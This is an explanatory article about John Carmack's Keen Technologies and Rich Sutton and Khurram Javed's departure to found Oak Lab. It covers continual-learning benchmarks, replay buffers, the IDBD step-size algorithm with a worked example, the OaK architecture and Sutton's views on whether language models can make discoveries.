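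Carmack would count only the scores from the last cycle, so an agent would have to learn quickly and also remember. It would have to play without being told which game it was playing and without switching to a separate set of weights for each one. It should at least beat BBF, a fast-learning Atari program, when BBF starts from scratch. That is a modest demand in principle, because by the last cycle the agent would already have played 800,000 frames of every game. Losing to BBF would mean that this experience had not helped the agent or had made it worse.

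In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) had criticised existing tests of continual learning for changing the task in unnatural ways and for not really putting a small agent in a big world. Carmack had an answer to the first criticism, since he saw "no moral difference" between reaching a new level and switching to a new game. The second is harder to answer, because single networks have learned many Atari games in parallel, so the benchmark's eight games are not too much for one network. The benchmark would show whether an agent forgets, but an agent could pass it and still be unable to cope with a world too large for it.

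Keen does not appear to have released the benchmark. Javed and colleagues do not mention it in their 2026 paper.

### How much of this came from Sutton

Carmack had chosen much of Keen's research direction before he partnered with Sutton, although the company's best-known work is about learning from experience in real time and half its researchers came from Sutton's circle. He was already avoiding language models, experimenting with games and hoping to put a lifetime of experience through a single system. Two years of working with Sutton could have influenced Carmack's 2025 account of that period, but his interviews from early 2023 support it.

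Sutton may have had more influence on Carmack before they worked together. Carmack read Sutton's textbook twice while teaching himself AI, and told Amii in 2023 that Sutton's work had been "formative". Keen has another link to Alberta through the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that runs the games in Physical Atari, which came from a group that included Marc Bellemare and Michael Bowling. Carmack picked Atari because of the existing research on it, and he could have done so without hiring anyone from Edmonton.

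The Alberta staff made a clearer difference to how Keen did the work. Javed designed the Robotroller. The agent sends each action as soon as it has chosen it and learns afterwards, following a scheme that Sutton and Patrick Pilarski had published with two colleagues in 2018. Keen also included the latest experience in every round of learning and judged the agent by its average reward, two smaller choices based on papers Sutton had co-written. Javed also brought knowledge of forgetting in neural networks, one of Keen's central problems, which he had been publishing on since 2019.

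It is harder to tell who introduced the emphasis on delay. Carmack may well have brought it from his years in virtual reality, where even a short lag between a head movement and the change in the picture is a serious fault, but the Alberta group had been writing about real-time learning since at least 2018. The sequential benchmark looks more like Carmack's idea, though he could have worked it out with the team.

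Keen's main paper mostly doesn't use the methods of the Alberta Plan. For example, the team chose the Physical Atari agent's step sizes by hand. *Swift-Sarsa* (2025), an algorithm by Javed and Sutton, is much closer to the plan because it learns a separate step size for each weight and uses each moment's experience as it arrives, but it is uncertain whether they developed it for Keen. The main paper's methods are only weak evidence against Sutton's influence on Keen's agenda, since a team testing a new robot has good reason to use a familiar algorithm. But Carmack did have doubts about the plan's approach. He said at Upper Bound that he and Sutton had "a lot of aligned views, with some healthy differences of opinion", and one was whether an agent could learn many tasks over several days without a replay buffer.

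## Why Sutton left Keen for Oak Lab in 2026

On 13 July 2026, Sutton wrote on X that he and Javed had left Keen and started a company called Oak Lab. He praised Carmack and Keen, and said he and Javed had "broken away" to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence" (quoted in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*).

The rest of the post makes the difference sound larger than "slightly". Sutton began with the companies' shared belief in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience while the system is running. He then called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him at greater length, saying that these methods needed "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" before they could support AI's more ambitious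 goals. Keen's Atari robot used deep learning methods of this kind.

Six days later, in Shanghai, he gave reporters a second reason. He told Jin that his three years at another for-profit company had been a good experience and had shown him that a separate organisation would allow more focus in research. Javed's hiring plans suggest that Sutton was thinking of agreement within the team. Javed told Sequoia Capital that Oak Lab will start with a few people who have thought about its ideas for a long time, because "everyone we hire has to come to see what we see". Sutton is unlikely to have meant that Keen was too big, since it had only six researchers in 2025.

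Carmack does not appear to have commented publicly on the departure, and Keen has not said who remains or announced any new work since. If nobody else has joined or left since May 2025, its researchers are Carmack, Modayil, Kennickell and Nestler.

### Learning without a replay buffer

The clearest practical difference between the companies is whether their systems reuse old data. Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying any, according to BetaKit, while Keen's Atari robot learned partly from random samples of its past experience.

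A replay buffer protects against catastrophic forgetting. When the greenhouse program trains in July, for example, the buffer mixes in some readings from January. But storing old readings takes memory, and retraining on them takes computing power. The readings can also go out of date, such as when the owner replaces the burner in spring. Without a buffer, the program needs another way to protect what it learned in January.

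Carmack had not settled the question. In his 2025 slides for Keen Technologies, he asked whether "a giant replay buffer" was enough. He called Adam, a widely used method for adjusting the weights of deep networks, "very hard to beat". But he also questioned backpropagation, the standard way to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, so he was not simply defending established methods against Sutton.

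Sutton has not named replay buffers or Adam as reasons for leaving, so it is only an inference that the disagreement over methods caused the split. He did go straight from Keen's and Oak Lab's shared beliefs to the faults of deep learning, which supports the inference. However, he and Javed had both put their names to the Physical Atari paper, which used a replay buffer and a conventional network, so they were evidently willing to use such methods to test a robot. Owning the company and choosing its staff may have mattered just as much.

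Javed has also argued that large laboratories avoid this kind of research because new algorithms will perform worse than the old ones at first, which a company committed to a product cannot accept. Keen had no product, so his explanation doesn't apply to it directly. But a small team still has to choose between getting a robot to play better with familiar methods and developing replacements for them.

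### A separate step size for every weight

Oak Lab's alternative starts with Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), an algorithm Sutton published in 1992. In the basic learning rule of the Alberta Plan, a weight changes by its step size times the error times the input. If every weight has the same step size, the rule adjusts the weight of every input present during an error, even if that input had nothing to do with the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a network, has this weakness, so noise gets into the weights over time.

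IDBD stores two more numbers for each weight. The first, β, sets the step size. The second, h, is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. At every moment the algorithm does four calculations for each weight, in this order:

new β = β + θ × error × input × h

step size = e^β, using the new β

new weight = weight + step size × error × input

new h = h × (1 − step size × input²) + step size × error × input

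If the bracket in the last line is negative, it counts as zero. θ is a small number that the designer chooses once for the whole system.

The first line is the most important. β goes up when the latest error moves the weight in the same direction as its recent changes, because those changes were too small, and goes down when the direction is opposite, because they were too large. The step size is e^β, so it is always positive.

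Suppose the greenhouse program predicts how many degrees the temperature will rise in the next 15 minutes. The burner is on, and the right answer is always 2. The program has two inputs. One is 1 whenever the burner is on. The other comes from a broken sensor that flips between 1 and −1 regardless of the temperature. Both weights start at 0, both step sizes at 0.1 and both values of h at 0. θ is 0.5, far higher than usual, to make the effect visible quickly.

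| Moment | Burner input | Sensor input | Error | Burner step size | Sensor step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2.00 | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.52 | 0.168 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1.46 | 0.262 | 0.075 |

At the first moment the program predicts 0 and is wrong by 2. It can't yet tell the two inputs apart, so both weights rise by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, and both values of h become 0.2. At the second moment the sensor has flipped, so the two weights cancel out, the prediction is 0 again, and the error is still 2. The burner's weight needs to rise again, so its β goes up by 0.5 × 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, while the sensor's weight now needs to fall, so its β goes down by 0.2. After four moments, the burner's step size is three and a half times the sensor's.

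Once the burner's weight is about right, its corrections also start to cancel out, and its step size stops growing. If the right answer changes in summer, the corrections point the same way again and the step size grows again. Sutton's original test in 1992 had twenty inputs, only five of which affected the right answer. Every twenty examples, the effect of one of those five reversed. IDBD gave those five much larger step sizes than the other fifteen.

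Adam and a similar method, RMSProp, also adjust each weight's changes separately, but they scale the changes according to how large recent corrections have been, which is called normalisation. In the greenhouse example, RMSProp would scale the burner and the sensor identically, because their corrections are equally large and differ only in direction. Adam also averages recent corrections, which removes some of the noise, but it scales the changes in much the same way. Degris, Javed and colleagues, including Sutton, criticised both methods in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) for relying on such rules of thumb. Sutton and Javed signed the paper as members of the University of Alberta four months after Sutton moved to Keen, so at least some of this research went on under the university's name.

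The 1992 version of IDBD works for a single layer of weights. In a deep network, a weight affects the output only through later weights, which are also changing, so working out whether a larger step would have helped is much harder. Sutton and Javed described NetworkIDBD, Oak Lab's version for deep networks, in the company's first research post. According to The Next Web, it learned the real pattern in their tests, while SGD failed to separate it from the noise. The Next Web gives no error rates and does not describe the networks or the data, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

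It also reports the result only against SGD, although Sutton and Javed say that Adam has the same weakness. If Carmack is right about how hard Adam is to beat, a comparison with a carefully tuned Adam would be more convincing. The test should also include several kinds of change, because learning methods often struggle with either gradual or sudden changes. Ferguson, Fyshe and White (2025) pointed this out in *Modelling human exploration with light-weight meta reinforcement learning algorithms*, where they studied a simplified IDBD as a model of human behaviour.

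### OaK and the 20-watt goal

Learned step sizes are one part of OaK, the larger design that Oak Lab wants to build. The name stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving that lasts for some time, such as warming the greenhouse floor before sunset. Sutton presented OaK at a conference in Edmonton in August 2025, while he was still at Keen and at least eleven months before Oak Lab existed.

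His abstract in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists three special features. All parts of the agent keep learning. The agent learns a separate step size for every weight by "online cross-validation", which uses each new experience to test whether earlier changes helped, as the second moment in the greenhouse example tested the first. The agent also keeps creating its own abstractions by inventing features, setting itself tasks based on them and learning options that it can plan with.

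Javed compares these abstractions to the private vocabulary of elite athletes, who have odd names for very specific movements, or no names at all if they train alone. Nobody could have given them the right concepts beforehand. But an agent that invents its own concepts will produce many useless ones, and it needs a way to choose which tasks to practise. Sutton suggested to Jin that the agent be rewarded for making progress in learning. A baby similarly plays with a toy until it has nothing more to learn from it, then gets bored and moves on. An agent watching random noise on a screen would earn very little reward, because its predictions would never improve.

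Sutton's greatest ambition is to build a mind that keeps its knowledge coherent, from tiny movements to planning a flight between cities. He told Sequoia's interviewers that people check a language model's knowledge during training and then freeze it. An agent that never stops learning has no such safeguard and could end up "drifting off into crazy land". OaK is supposed to prevent this, but he has not shown that it does.

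Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters, or weights, that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed called this "impossible" with current technology, since storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts by itself. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported him with a rough calculation, in which computing improves twofold every 18 months:

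2^(10 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 100

On this estimate, an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 in ten years. In five years the improvement would only be about tenfold, so an agent would have to run on 200 watts today to reach 20 by then. The estimate depends on energy efficiency improving as fast as computing power has in the past. Javed believes the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts, but Oak Lab has not demonstrated one.

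Oak Lab may need new hardware as well as better algorithms. Sutton told Jin that conventional computers waste energy by constantly moving data between memory and processor, and that computers would be far more efficient if they processed data where they stored it. Oak Lab has announced no plans to make such chips, so it may have to wait for another company to make them.

### Can language models make discoveries?

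In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he put at 20% to 25% of intelligence. He objects to treating them as all of intelligence. In June 2026, The Decoder reports, he argued that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot evaluate its own output, and therefore cannot make real discoveries. To discover something, a system has to try variations, judge the results and keep what works.

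In *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, 钟 (2026) illustrated this with AlphaGo, which first learned from human games. Its successor AlphaZero played only against itself and found moves that no person had taught it. Every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, which gave AlphaZero a reliable measure of how well it had played.

Mathematics provides strong evidence against Sutton's claim. In 2026, AI systems solved major problems that had been open for decades. They cannot have copied the proofs, because nobody had written them. These systems have made discoveries, if finding a proof that generations of mathematicians missed counts as one.

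Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case. "We can do the math things," he told Sequoia's interviewers, because the rules are known in advance, as they are in Go. In a proof written in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics, the computer can determine exactly what each step leads to. The rules of a draughty greenhouse aren't known in advance, so an agent there would first have to learn how the building behaves and then plan with what it had learned. Sutton considers this the big ability that AI still lacks.

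This explains why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. When a computer can reliably tell a correct proof from a wrong one, developers can train a system by trial and error, which is close to what Sutton has long recommended. But this does not justify the claim about discovery. Lean can reject a wrong proof, but the system still has to find a correct one among more possible sequences of steps than any computer could try. The rules of Go are also known, and Sutton said AlphaZero's success made him feel vindicated. It would be inconsistent to count AlphaZero's new moves as discoveries but not the new proofs.

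He also said that AI had no examples of learning a model of the world and then planning with it, though he allowed that someone might find one. MuZero, which DeepMind built several years earlier, is a counterexample, because it learned its own model of Go and Atari games and used it to choose moves. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to abstractions that a system discovers for itself, because existing models mostly predict the next second or millisecond. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, and it describes what OaK is supposed to add.

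Javed's best example of the remaining gap is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Engineers could train it on artificial data, but only after experts had worked out what the data should look like. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts. Existing methods might also learn this way if the drone could crash enough times, so it would be a good test of whether Oak Lab's methods are more efficient.

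Sutton told Jin that he was somewhat disappointed with the past eight years of AI, in which companies had become absorbed in human data. He predicted that in another eight years, learning from experience would have as much support as language models have now. His former student David Silver has also founded a startup around learning from experience, and Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, has started one to build systems that model the world.

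### Oak Lab's funding and Sutton's posts in Alberta

When Sutton spoke to Jin on 19 July, he said Oak Lab's fundraising was going well but that nothing was final, and he named no amount or investors. Sequoia, which had invested in Keen, may also invest in Oak Lab. "I talked to you guys about investing today," Sutton told its partners during their interview. The partners asked some sceptical questions, but they were speaking to founders whose company they might fund, so the friendly tone of the conversation is not independent evidence that Oak Lab's plan will work.

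The company's location is uncertain. The only evidence for Toronto is a short news item in The Decoder, which says that Sutton launched the company there. BetaKit gives no location.

Sutton probably still has his posts at the University of Alberta and Amii. Amii (2025) called him its Chief Scientific Advisor that August, and 钟 described him as a professor at the university two days after he announced Oak Lab. The first description predates his departure from Keen and the second may have relied on an older biography, so neither is conclusive. But there is no report that he gave up either post, and he had kept both while working for DeepMind and then Keen. He had also combined academic and commercial work as an adviser to the Royal Bank of Canada's machine learning research group, a role he took in 2017, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia.

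Sutton kept his role at Openmind, his non-profit, and described it to Jin as complementary to Oak Lab. Openmind is working with a Chinese company, Tashan Technology, on a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, where robots will learn by trial and error for months at a time. Ordinary robots are built to carry out precise instructions and soon break when they experiment. His colleagues at Keen had already had this problem with the plastic gears of their Atari robot.
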